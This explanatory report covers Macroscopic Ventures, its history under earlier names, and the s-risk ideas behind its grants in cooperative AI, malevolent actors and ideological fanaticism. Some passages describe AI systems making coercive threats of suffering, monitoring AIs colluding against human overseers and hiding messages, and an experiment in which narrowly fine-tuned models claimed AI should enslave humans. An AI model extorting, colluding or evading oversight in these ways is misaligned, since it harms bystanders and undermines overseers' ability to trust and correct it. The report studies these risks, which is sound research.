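# Macroscopic Ventures and the reduction of s-risks: its strategy and theory of change

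## The organisation, the idea of s-risks and the mission under three names

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit in Basel that makes grants and investments in artificial intelligence, long-term risks to society and animal welfare. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It took its present name later, as the wiki entry *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum still used the old one in December 2023. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The organisation gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the forum's newer entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*. It says in its profile on the nonprofit job board Idealist, also titled *Macroscopic Ventures*, that it has a team of 14, spends up to $100 million a year and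 expects to spend "significantly more" in future. The two figures are compatible because the larger one is a ceiling and includes investments.

Some of the charity's early money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of the charity, was FTX's chief of staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Donnelly had swapped $562,000 of salary for 11.2 million FTT, FTX's own digital token, at a staff price of 5 cents each. At Donnelly's request, FTX sent the tokens to the charity as a grant. Public trading opened weeks later at $1, and the charity made millions by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the report, *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*. Donnelly's lawyer answered that the tokens were unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", and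 that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct. The law firm Mintz repeats this in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*. The charity also bought shares in the AI company Anthropic in its first two large funding rounds, Series A and Series B.

CERR's wealth has swung widely. Successive editors of the EA Forum wiki put its equity at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, most of it in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 the figure was about $200 million. The editors did not record what the assets were, so the share of these swings that came from FTT is unknown.

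### What an s-risk is

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The future could hold far more minds than the present does if people or machines settle other star systems, or if computers come to run minds of their own. If many of those minds had bad lives, their total suffering could far exceed any in history. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni offers factory farming as the nearest precedent. Industrial growth made most people richer, but it also raised the number of land animals killed for meat to about 70 billion a year by 2020. DiGiovanni acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether a digital mind could suffer at all.

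The guide sorts s-risks by cause, following a scheme by the researcher Tobias Baumann:

- *Incidental* s-risks are side effects. Somebody pursues another goal, and the cheapest way to reach it causes suffering on a huge scale. A future civilisation might run its economy on the labour of astronomical numbers of digital minds and never ask whether the work hurts them.
- *Agential* s-risks are intentional. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology and a permanent hold on power is the plainest case. DiGiovanni also counts conflicts in which AI systems cause suffering as a tactic after failing to reach a compromise, even if none of them wants suffering for its own sake.
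- *Natural* s-risks need no agent. Animals on a great many other planets may be living with hunger, predation and disease, and a civilisation able to help them might leave them to it.

These scenarios are speculative. DiGiovanni grants that there is no direct evidence for them, that most agents have little reason to want suffering, and that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. The guide's case for working on s-risks rests on how bad they would be, how few people work on them, and the hope that avoiding the very worst outcomes is easier than securing a very good one.

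S-risks overlap with existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI system that wiped out humanity and then filled the galaxy with suffering minds would be both. If a virus killed everyone and nothing followed, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. In the example, the future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. That is about 140 trillion times the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020, so the event counts as an s-risk. But there are still ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Althaus and Gloor do not count the event as an existential risk because it hardly reduces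 humanity's potential, except in the weak sense that the unhappy beings might have been happy too.

How worrying the example is depends on one's moral views. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. On these views, 10^25 miserable lives are a catastrophe whatever else exists. Someone who thinks happiness can offset an equal amount of suffering would call the same future a triumph. This disagreement caused trouble for a fund with close ties to the people who developed the idea of s-risks, as described below.

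### The Effective Altruism Foundation and its research institute

Much of the early work on s-risks came from one Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute. The institute is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity devoted to reducing s-risks from advanced AI. It dates its founding to July 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and in 2014 it spent $28,422, according to CLR's *Transparency* page. EAF also raised money from professional poker players and campaigned for farm animals, among other things, before it settled on s-risks from AI. It moved from Basel to Berlin and then, in 2019, to London. In 2020 it combined its own s-risk work with the institute's under the new name, according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. CLR's operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021,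 and EAF closed in 2025.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) stated its purpose openly. In its plans for 2018, it wrote that it "strives towards a world without extreme suffering", and it named s-risks in the next sentence. In its plans for 2020, it described its mission as building a community of people "working on reducing risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)".

This group had two recorded kinds of link with CERR, the first of which was advice. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* says that staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had started advising CERR "as planned", and describes CERR as a new nonprofit with a mission to improve quality of life. CLR says in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that through this advice it helped to scale up the field of cooperative AI, which is research on making AI systems, and people using them, better at reaching outcomes that benefit all sides. CLR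 was still legally a project of EAF in 2021, so the advice came from inside the foundation that had made s-risks its cause.

The other link is money, which went from Macroscopic to CLR. CLR names Macroscopic among its institutional funders, next to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the EA Forum entry lists CLR among Macroscopic's past grantees. Despite this support, CLR had to cut its 2023 budget well below that of 2022 because of a funding shortfall.

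Advice and grants do not amount to control, nor do they make CERR an offshoot of EAF. The shared city is even weaker evidence of a link, since EAF had already moved from Basel to Berlin when CERR began. The similarity in subject matter is stronger evidence. In its plans for 2020, written around the time CERR was getting started, the Effective Altruism Foundation made conflict involving advanced AI its main research topic. It also listed topics it thought "very important" that did not fit the agenda, including s-risks from "hatred, sadism, and other kinds of malevolence" and whether to campaign for the rights of sentient digital minds. Macroscopic's priorities today include conflict between AI systems, malevolent people and the welfare of AI systems. The match could come from CLR's advice, or from people with similar values reading the same literature. Either way, it shows that the present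 priorities have a history in work on s-risks, whatever terms the organisation uses for them.

### How the mission reads under each name

CERR described itself most clearly in 2021, when it committed $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperative AI. In a short funder's statement on the foundation's website, CERR said that it enabled and coordinated research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". The statement does not mention "s-risk" or "suffering". The first EA Forum wiki entry on CERR, from May 2021, used almost the same wording as CERR's statement. An AI-written abstract of CERR's Swiss company record, business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021), also gives quality of life as the purpose and adds research on technological risks and ways to prevent them.

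CERR's phrase "quality of life" may express a general wish to make later generations better off, or it may use "quality" in the narrower sense found in the literature on s-risks. Althaus and Gloor recommend work that improves "the future's overall quality", meaning how much suffering and happiness the future contains, in contrast to work that only makes sure there is a future. EAF used similar language when it launched a fund for reducing s-risks in 2018. CERR's phrase fits both readings equally well, so it does not show on its own which one CERR meant.

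The organisation's mission did not visibly change when it became Polaris Ventures in 2022. In December 2023 its EA Forum entry still described Polaris as "improving the quality of life of future generations". The entry listed grants in artificial intelligence, decision theory, game theory, cause prioritization (comparing problems by how much good a donation can do), population ethics (how to value the creation of new lives) and peace and conflict studies. Volunteer editors wrote that list, and an EA Forum revision from May 2021 already gave nearly the same fields under the earlier name, CERR. To a reader who knows the subject, these fields suggest research on s-risks from conflict, with game theory used to explain why bargaining fails and population ethics to judge how much the resulting misery counts, though each of these academic fields also has other uses.

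The wording changed with the third name. Macroscopic says on Idealist that it supports people "helping to build a future guided by reason and compassion". The text no longer mentions future generations or their quality of life, and instead lists problems: AI governance, policy and welfare, cooperative AI, "fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors", and animal welfare. AI welfare here means the interests of AI systems, if they can have experiences that are good or bad for them. The words "s-risk" and "suffering" are again absent, and the closest term is "compassion". Still, concern for the possible interests of animals and machines is at least what one would expect from people who worry about suffering wherever it occurs.

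Outsiders and partners have described the work in other terms. The EA Forum entry, last edited in April 2026, calls Macroscopic a nonprofit "focused on reducing existential risks from conflict", along with catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and on improving AI welfare. The entry's editors chose the word "existential", which covers some s-risks but not others, such as the one in Althaus and Gloor's example. Readers who take it as the organisation's own description of its aims could be misled.

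*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that the Astralis Foundation ran in collaboration with Macroscopic in the autumn of 2026, moves further towards the usual vocabulary of AI safety. It offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. Its list of extreme risks covers biological and cyber weapons, power that nobody could check, permanent human disempowerment and "total human extinction", but not s-risks. Because Astralis ran the call, the list need not reflect how Macroscopic's staff rank these dangers.

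### A dispute over "worst-case risks"

The vocabulary of s-risks had meanwhile proved awkward for a related body, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In November 2018 EAF announced a new grantmaking fund, later the CLR Fund, and wrote that its mission was "to address worst-case risks (s-risks) from artificial intelligence". In the comments under *Launching the EAF Fund*, a reader quoted the example of 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy beings and called it "a pretty amazing outcome", certainly not something to prevent. The reader asked whether the fund's managers, if they saw such a future as a worst case, regarded human extinction as comparatively benign.

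One of the fund's managers agreed to change the phrase because the reader's view was common and "reflects many ethical perspectives". On extinction, the manager admitted to holding something like the view the reader feared, while a fellow manager, Jonas, thought the mostly happy future was vastly better. The manager said grants would not depend on this question, because the fund wanted to avoid anything that was mildly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. EAF then rewrote the mission as reducing "the worst s-risks", which removed the claim that every s-risk is a worst case.

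The definition of an s-risk also changed. CLR later defined s-risks as events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Another commenter pointed out that, on one reading, this definition excludes catastrophes that are almost certain to happen. Suppose that a terrible event has probability *p*, and that the future would contain suffering *A* if it happened and *B* if it did not. Expected suffering is then *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. On this reading, the event is an s-risk if *A* is far above that expectation, so the gap between them, (1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*), must be large. At the commenter's figure of 99.9999999 per cent, the gap is only a billionth of *A* − *B*, the suffering the event would add.

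The commenter's fix was to compare *A* with *B* directly and ask whether the difference is large relative to expected suffering. This works, but it makes whether an event counts as an s-risk depend on how likely people think other, worse events are. Somebody who expected much greater suffering from elsewhere might no longer count even the 10^25 unhappy beings as an s-risk.

The fund's managers had "seriously considered" calling it the S-risk Fund, but decided against it because they expected the name to make fundraising harder among people new to such ideas, such as poker professionals. A commenter replied that with a vague name, people may give because they know the fundraisers, without understanding the goal. The managers said that they always told donors about the focus on suffering, and that they might rename the fund if a good idea for a name came up.

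So a year before CERR existed, people at a related charity had two reasons to use the term sparingly. It could misdescribe what others value, and it could put donors off. In 2019, after working with a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, EAF wrote guidelines on how to discuss pessimistic views of the long-term future. It advised writers to consider stressing moral cooperation and uncertainty, to focus on practical questions where possible, and to anticipate misunderstandings. CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. Macroscopic's list of practical problems is consistent with this advice. But the commitment was CLR's, and an organisation that started out with a co-founder's tokens had little reason to worry about putting donors off. CERR may have chosen its words for other reasons, such as that its founders cared about more than s-risks.

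## Preventing conflict between AI systems: the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, to which CERR committed $15 million in 2021, works on the problem of conflict between AI systems, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ranks among the most important sources of s-risks. In its statements about its grants in this field, CERR did not explain how such conflict could lead to extreme suffering. CLR did so in Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, so the argument below is CLR's.

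### How a failed bargain could cause suffering

Suppose that several powerful AI systems bargain on behalf of principals (the people, companies or states whose goals they pursue), and that those goals conflict. One system may find that the easiest way to win a concession is to threaten something another system values. If the other system values the welfare of people or digital minds, the threat can be to make them suffer, even if the threatener's only goal is the concession. If the target gives in, the threatener has lost almost nothing. But the target may refuse, because it doubts the threat or has a policy of never yielding to one. If the threatener has already bound itself to act, it then carries out the threat.

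CLR thinks such threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as an example of how dangerous threats between great powers have already been.

It is not obvious why capable systems would fight, since fighting destroys value that they could have shared. A standard bargaining model from the study of war illustrates the problem. Systems A and B dispute a resource worth 100 to each of them. In a fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 15. A's expected payoff from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting. That range is 30 wide, which equals the total amount that fighting would destroy.

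Now suppose A has a secret advantage and puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects 75 from a fight and will not accept less. B expects 35, so it will concede at most 65, and no deal is possible. In this model, bargaining fails whenever the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the combined cost of fighting. Here the gap is 0.4, so the product is 40, which exceeds the combined cost of 30.

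A could try to close the gap by revealing its advantage. But B may suspect a bluff, and a secret weapon can lose its value once the enemy has seen it. AI systems might do this better than people if they could inspect each other's code. They would still have little reason to spare bystanders, because in the model only losses that A or B cares about widen the range of acceptable deals.

Bargaining can also fail when both sides agree on the odds. In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose A and B are considering a 60–40 split, and both agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight today but, because it is growing, will have a 0.9 chance next year. A could then expect 75 from a fight, so it would reopen the deal and leave B with at most 25. B can already expect 25 by fighting today, so, leaving aside what it would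 earn in the meantime, it would gain nothing by waiting and would probably lose something. Both could avoid the fight if B could believe a promise from A to keep to the 60–40 split.

Advanced AI systems might be able to make such promises believable, for instance by handing a task to another system whose instructions the other side can audit. But a system with that ability can also commit itself to an excessive demand. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can immediately verify the other's move, both may do so, and their demands will add up to 120 per cent. Each AI could promise to back down if it sees an incompatible demand, but that would invite the other to make one, so it may prefer to keep its demand fixed.

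### Safe Pareto improvements

One response is to accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. More formally, let *p* be the list of the agents' strategies and *f* a way of transforming them. *f* is an SPI if, for every *p* in some set of possible strategies, each agent's payoff under *f*(*p*) is at least as high as under *p*.

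In simulated conflict, A and B bargain as they otherwise would, but agree beforehand that if talks fail, they will run a simulated war and honour its result. In the example where A demands at least 75 and B offers at most 65, talks still fail, but neither side loses 15 in a real fight. If A's true chance of winning is 0.6, A's expected payoff rises from 45 to 60 and B's from 25 to 40. Both sides also expect to gain when they disagree about the odds. A, which estimates its chance of winning at 0.9, expects 90 instead of 75, and B, which estimates its own at 0.5, expects 50 instead of 35.

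Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A system that cares about preventing suffering builds a successor that also cares about something harmless, such as whether anyone writes down a particular meaningless number. The successor gives in to threats against the harmless goal as often as it would have given in to threats of suffering. If the harmless threat is also slightly easier to carry out, an extortionist will prefer it, and nobody suffers when bargaining fails. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

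Getting each party to agree is harder. When a failed negotiation does less harm, both sides have a reason to ask for more. In the example, A expects 90 from a simulated war, so it might refuse anything below 90, where it would have accepted 75 before. B could foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni therefore wants each agent's demands to be the same as if the other had not joined the scheme, a condition called participation independence. Agents might also insist on different SPIs, which would bring back the problem that SPIs were meant to solve. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé have found conditions under which every agent would choose the same SPI. Their result assumes that the agents commit independently of each other and can verify how the others would have acted in other circumstances.

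Research on SPIs may not be urgent, since DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use them by default. The case for working on them now is that early systems, or the people running them, might rule SPIs out by mistake. For example, a developer might guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, with no one left to approve the change. This scenario is remote, and a reader of the agenda asked the Center on Long-Term Risk for a list of concrete situations in which SPIs should help. The request seems fair, since the theory is much more developed than any account of who would use it and when.

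### CERR's two grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation first appeared publicly in *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a *Nature* commentary by Allan Dafoe and five colleagues published on 4 May 2021. The University of Waterloo quotes a passage in which they call for more research on cooperative games, norms and the institutions that promote cooperation, and urge AI researchers to work with other disciplines, from psychology to history. The field includes preventing war between powerful systems, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* extends it to anything that improves the joint welfare of people and machines.

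Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and government, all co-wrote the commentary and were among the five people the Cooperative AI Foundation first named as prospective trustees. The other two were Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, and CERR's co-founder Ruairi Donnelly. A later list from the foundation omits Amodei and Donnelly but includes Clifton, who wrote CLR's agenda and is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. Clifton's path from CLR to Macroscopic and the foundation's board is better evidence that CLR's reasoning influenced the programme than anything CERR published about it. But the original commitment came first, and the foundation's mission, to make advanced AI better at cooperating in ways that help everyone, does not depend on CLR's reasoning.

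CERR also funded research directly. In September 2021 it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer start the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, according to the EA Forum. The Cooperative AI Foundation made its first major grant, of $500,000, to the same lab, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The lab aims to build a game theory suited to autonomous AI agents. Conitzer argues that designers can make such agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, which may offer new ways to avoid outcomes that are bad for all sides.

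CERR gave a broad reason for the grant, which was that AI would play a growing role in society and cooperative intelligence should be an important part of it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The choice of recipient is more informative, because Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote the paper that formalized SPIs, and Oesterheld is now at Carnegie Mellon too. CERR's money thus gave a university base to an idea that began at CLR as a way to defuse threats, though Oesterheld had already presented it at a conference in 2021.

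### What the foundation has produced

The foundation's other early grant was $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt's work at Oxford on how AI agents learn alongside each other. It has since added PhD fellowships, seminars and a summer school, and it appointed its first chief executive in September 2026. Its most substantial publication has 44 authors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, for example in a market where they should compete.

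The report also identifies seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- *Information asymmetries:* one agent knows something that another does not, as A does in the bargaining example.
- *Network effects:* a small change in some agents, or in the links between them, changes how the whole group behaves.
- *Selection pressures:* training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour.
- *Destabilising dynamics:* agents that keep adapting to each other set off feedback loops.
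- *Commitment and trust:* agents miss out on gains because they cannot make credible promises, or they use credible commitments to make threats.
- *Emergent agency:* harmless systems combine into a group with new goals or abilities.
- *Multi-agent security:* groups of agents create new weaknesses and new kinds of attack.

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its own principal will not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. The bargaining example supports this, since A and B could both be serving their principals faithfully when they decide to fight.

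In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, in a funding call worth up to $10 million, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The call offers grants of up to $1 million for work on the safety of large populations of agents that belong to different people and companies. Applicants can propose realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents behave, stress tests of the systems agents use to establish identity and make commitments, or methods of oversight. The 2025 report is one of three papers that inspired the call, and Clifton's 2020 work is on a long list of earlier influences.

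The partners have not published how much each is paying, so the $10 million does not show how much Macroscopic is spending. It does suggest that the original $15 million helped build a field that larger institutions now consider worth funding. The foundation's share of the credit is hard to judge, because companies had their own reasons to study interacting agents once they began to deploy them.

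### Could better cooperation do harm?

For these grants to reduce s-risks, researchers have to find methods that prevent destructive conflict, and developers have to build those methods into the systems that bargain over the highest stakes. The foundation is well placed to reach developers, since its trustees and advisers include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the same research could make AI systems better at harming people.

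Some safety schemes use one AI to check another, and they fail if the two cooperate against their human overseers. A commenter raised this problem under a post by Cecilia Elena Tilli, who works at the foundation. Tilli (2024), in *Cooperative AI*, replied that the field also studies collusion, and that the foundation's grant call at the time prioritized detecting and preventing it. This only partly answers the concern, because a promise to cooperate if and only if the other side makes the same promise can keep two AIs from betraying each other, but two AIs that should be reporting on each other could use the same kind of promise to keep quiet. Funding detection research helps, but the methods have to keep up with the agents' ability to hide what they are doing.

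The worry about extortion is closer to CLR's concerns. Tilli acknowledges that understanding other agents, communicating credibly and making commitments are also the skills needed for "deception, manipulation and extortion". Tilli replies that others are developing these skills anyway, so the task is to encourage their beneficial uses and suppress the harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls this differential progress, and wants to advance skills that improve welfare in many settings faster than skills that also serve coercion. It concedes that an agent able to honour agreements could use the same ability to commit to coercive threats.

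Differential progress works only if researchers can tell the two kinds of skill apart in advance, which they often cannot do for the ability to make commitments. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on limiting this ability in AI systems, but such limits would weaken promises as well as threats. In a comment under Tilli's post, Lukas Gloor, co-author of the 2016 article on astronomical suffering, proposed the narrower approach of selecting the parts of the field that robustly reduce conflict, and named SPIs and bargaining in crises as promising candidates. SPIs fit this requirement unusually well because they are meant to leave each side's demands unchanged. The Cooperative AI Foundation has shown some interest in both sides of the problem. It says it hosted a seminar on SPIs in March 2026 and has funded a project at Uppsala University to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems.

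### How much of the work bears on s-risks

Most of the foundation's output concerns more ordinary failures. The 2025 report lists 33 problems under its failure modes and risk factors, and only two are about extortion. A more generous count that includes social dilemmas, military uses, bargaining and the remaining commitment problems comes to seven. The other 26 include errors that spread through networks, hidden messages between agents and swarm attacks. Many of these could be dangerous, but they have no special connection with suffering on an astronomical scale.

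The 2026 call is even further from CLR's scenario. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives sudden bursts of economic activity and new security problems as examples of what might go wrong. The call does cover research on how agents make and verify commitments, which could matter for threats. But anyone who funded the foundation purely to reduce s-risks would also be paying for a lot of other work.

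That may have been a deliberate trade-off. When the CLR agenda came out, Clifton said it favoured topics that were especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people with other priorities. A narrow programme on threats and suffering would probably have attracted fewer academics and partners. The drawback is that a broad field can thrive while the work most relevant to s-risks stays small. CLR estimated the worldwide effort on SPIs in 2026 at about 2.5 full-time workers when it announced a training programme meant to increase that number.

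The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* says that two newer agendas cover most of its current work, though its broad 2020 agenda still influences its priorities. In the first, on SPIs, CLR aims to test whether current models make commitments that would rule SPIs out, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. The second is on model personas, the patterns of character that language models pick up in training. In one experiment, Jan Betley, CLR's Niels Warncke and their colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then produced malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

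In mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk decided to narrow its persona research to malevolent personas. This work goes beyond the scenario in which bargaining fails between parties that don't want suffering. An AI with a malicious character might cause suffering without any dispute, and one with spiteful tendencies would be harder to bargain with.

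## Malevolent actors, fanatical ideologies and AI welfare

An AI system is dangerous if it has a malicious character or obeys a malicious owner. If the owner is cruel, aligning the system with the owner's wishes makes that cruelty more effective. David Althaus is an author of two essays that set out this worry at length. In its public profile, Macroscopic lists malevolence and fanaticism among its concerns but does not explain how they could lead to an s-risk.

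### Malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020) begin *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* by noting that dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Psychologists call these three traits, together with Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), the dark tetrad.

Althaus and Baumann think people with malevolent traits often rise to power, and Hitler is one of their examples. The traits seem to make people want power more and to remove scruples about lying and killing to get it. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of people had these traits and were each 20 times as likely as anyone else to become a dictator, about 17 per cent of dictators would have them. The real numbers are unknown, and the historical evidence is partly circular, because people judge dead dictators' personalities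 largely by their atrocities.

Advanced technology could make such a person's power permanent. Stalin's and Mao's rule ended when they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. With advanced AI, a ruler could watch everyone and crush any revolt. Whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer, might also let a ruler stay in power after death. Althaus and Baumann therefore count malevolent people with such technology as a source of both existential risks and s-risks. Even without it, they expect malevolent leaders to make other dangers worse, for example by inflaming international conflicts.

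Their main proposal is to develop measures of malevolence that people cannot cheat, and to use them for screening. An ordinary questionnaire would not work, since a manipulative candidate will give the right answers. Physical reactions are harder to fake, but the evidence so far is limited. Clare Diane, writing on the EA Forum, describes a study in which people who scored higher on a scale of "meanness" showed slightly less pupil widening in response to emotional stimuli. The correlations were far too weak to justify barring anyone from office. Even with a good test, someone would need the authority to impose it, and a dictator would refuse to take it.

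Other proposals concern the technology itself. According to the summary of the essay in the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, developers could reduce malevolent traits in AI training environments, and anyone chosen for brain emulation should score low on malevolence. The same entry reports that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours rated the problem a "potential highest priority area". In its own profile, also titled *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours now recommends the area only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer promising openings there than in its top problems.

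### Fanatical ideologies

A malevolent dictator needs followers, and most of them are not psychopaths. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Clare Harris and their co-authors turn to the beliefs that move such followers. They define ideological fanaticism by three features:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
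- readiness to use any means, including extreme violence

The paper argues that fanaticism leads to the worst results only when certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence are all strong. Somebody who hates an enemy but has doubts can still change course, and a hateful person who rejects violence does little damage. Many fanatics will die for their cause, whereas malevolent people mostly look after themselves. Leaders such as Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot were both fanatical and malevolent.

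The essay's best-known claim is that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The authors listed 116 episodes of mass violence that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total, and judged the motives behind each. They excluded accidental famines and epidemics. The ten deadliest episodes account for 181 million deaths, or 68 per cent of the total. The two exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, mainly to rivalry between states.

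The count of eight depends on how one divides historical events. The authors split the Second World War into three entries but acknowledge that it could be one. Merging them would leave six fanatical episodes out of eight, and two more events would move up to complete the ten. The share of deaths is a more robust measure. The authors attribute 174 million deaths to fanatical actors, or 69 per cent of the total. Their percentages imply a total of roughly 253 million, somewhat below the 266 million they give elsewhere, but the share is still 65 per cent if one uses the larger figure. How they classify motives matters more than this discrepancy, and the authors, who say they are not historians, are unsure about many cases.

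A reader objected that it is circular to count only intentional killings and then find fanaticism. Althaus answered that people also kill on purpose for land, money or strategic advantage, so the result could have been different. That seems right. But the choice to count intentional deaths rests on the authors' prediction that technology will end most accidental and natural harm, so that the amount of suffering would depend mainly on what powerful people want.

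### Why belief in endless punishment is worse than ambition

A conqueror who only wants power may use torture to frighten rebels or extract information, but no longer needs it once he is safe. Someone who thinks the wicked deserve endless pain wants the suffering itself, and total victory makes it easier to inflict. Selfish ambition is also easier to satisfy. The essay suggests that most egoists would be content with a galaxy or two, whereas a moral demand for punishment grows with the number of people thought to deserve it. Others could offer the fanatic something in return for stopping, but a fanatic may regard any bargain as a betrayal.

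Such a person might use advanced AI to build a hell. The authors think that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they controlled only 1 per cent of the reachable universe. This is an agential s-risk, meaning one in which somebody intends the harm.

A survey of 3,082 adults in six countries measured how common the wish for eternal punishment is. Of these, 1,084 remained after the removal of people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave inconsistent numbers. Respondents counted as holding the wish only if they agreed that humanity should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of extreme pain for the most evil people, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. The share meeting all three criteria was 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia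 and Turkey. Agreement that humanity should create hell correlated modestly with sadism, at 0.25.

These figures are startling, but they come from paid online participants answering questions about something nobody can do. Filtering removed about two thirds of the original sample, so the remaining respondents may not represent their countries. The authors also know of no serious theologian who has argued for building a hell, and they expect most believers to find the idea blasphemous. The survey makes it harder to say that nobody could want such a thing, but it doesn't show how likely a person who wants it is to gain control of advanced AI.

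### The authors' link with Macroscopic

Althaus very probably works for Macroscopic, though the evidence is indirect. In a forum comment, Althaus wrote that "we" had planned to give about $30 million that year, "as stated on our website", and might later give more than $100 million a year. The comment does not name the organisation, but the figures match Macroscopic's 2025 grants and its yearly ceiling. Ruairi Donnelly, Macroscopic's co-founder, and Jesse Clifton, now one of its grantmaking officers, gave feedback on the fanaticism essay.

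The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published the 2020 essay on its website, and it is unclear whether CERR had any part in it. Volunteer editors list it as further reading in the EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic. So the essays are good evidence of how at least one person close to the grantmaking thinks, but they are not statements of Macroscopic's policy.

### Keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands

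Changing fanatics' minds is hard. According to the fanaticism essay, work on AI is likely to achieve more. The EA Forum entry on Macroscopic gives compute governance and information security as examples of such work.

Compute governance means tracking and controlling the specialised chips needed to train and run advanced AI. The paper compares it with controls on uranium, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so that only nine states have them today. A government that knows where the chips are can restrict sales to dangerous regimes. The paper also argues for keeping the largest data centres out of autocracies, where a ruler could seize the machines or copy the models on them.

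Chip controls achieve little if someone can steal a trained model. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are a file that a thief can copy. The thief still needs chips to run the model but avoids the far larger cost of developing it. Information security is therefore the second barrier. The essay cites the think tank RAND's view that AI companies are not ready for attacks by the most capable states.

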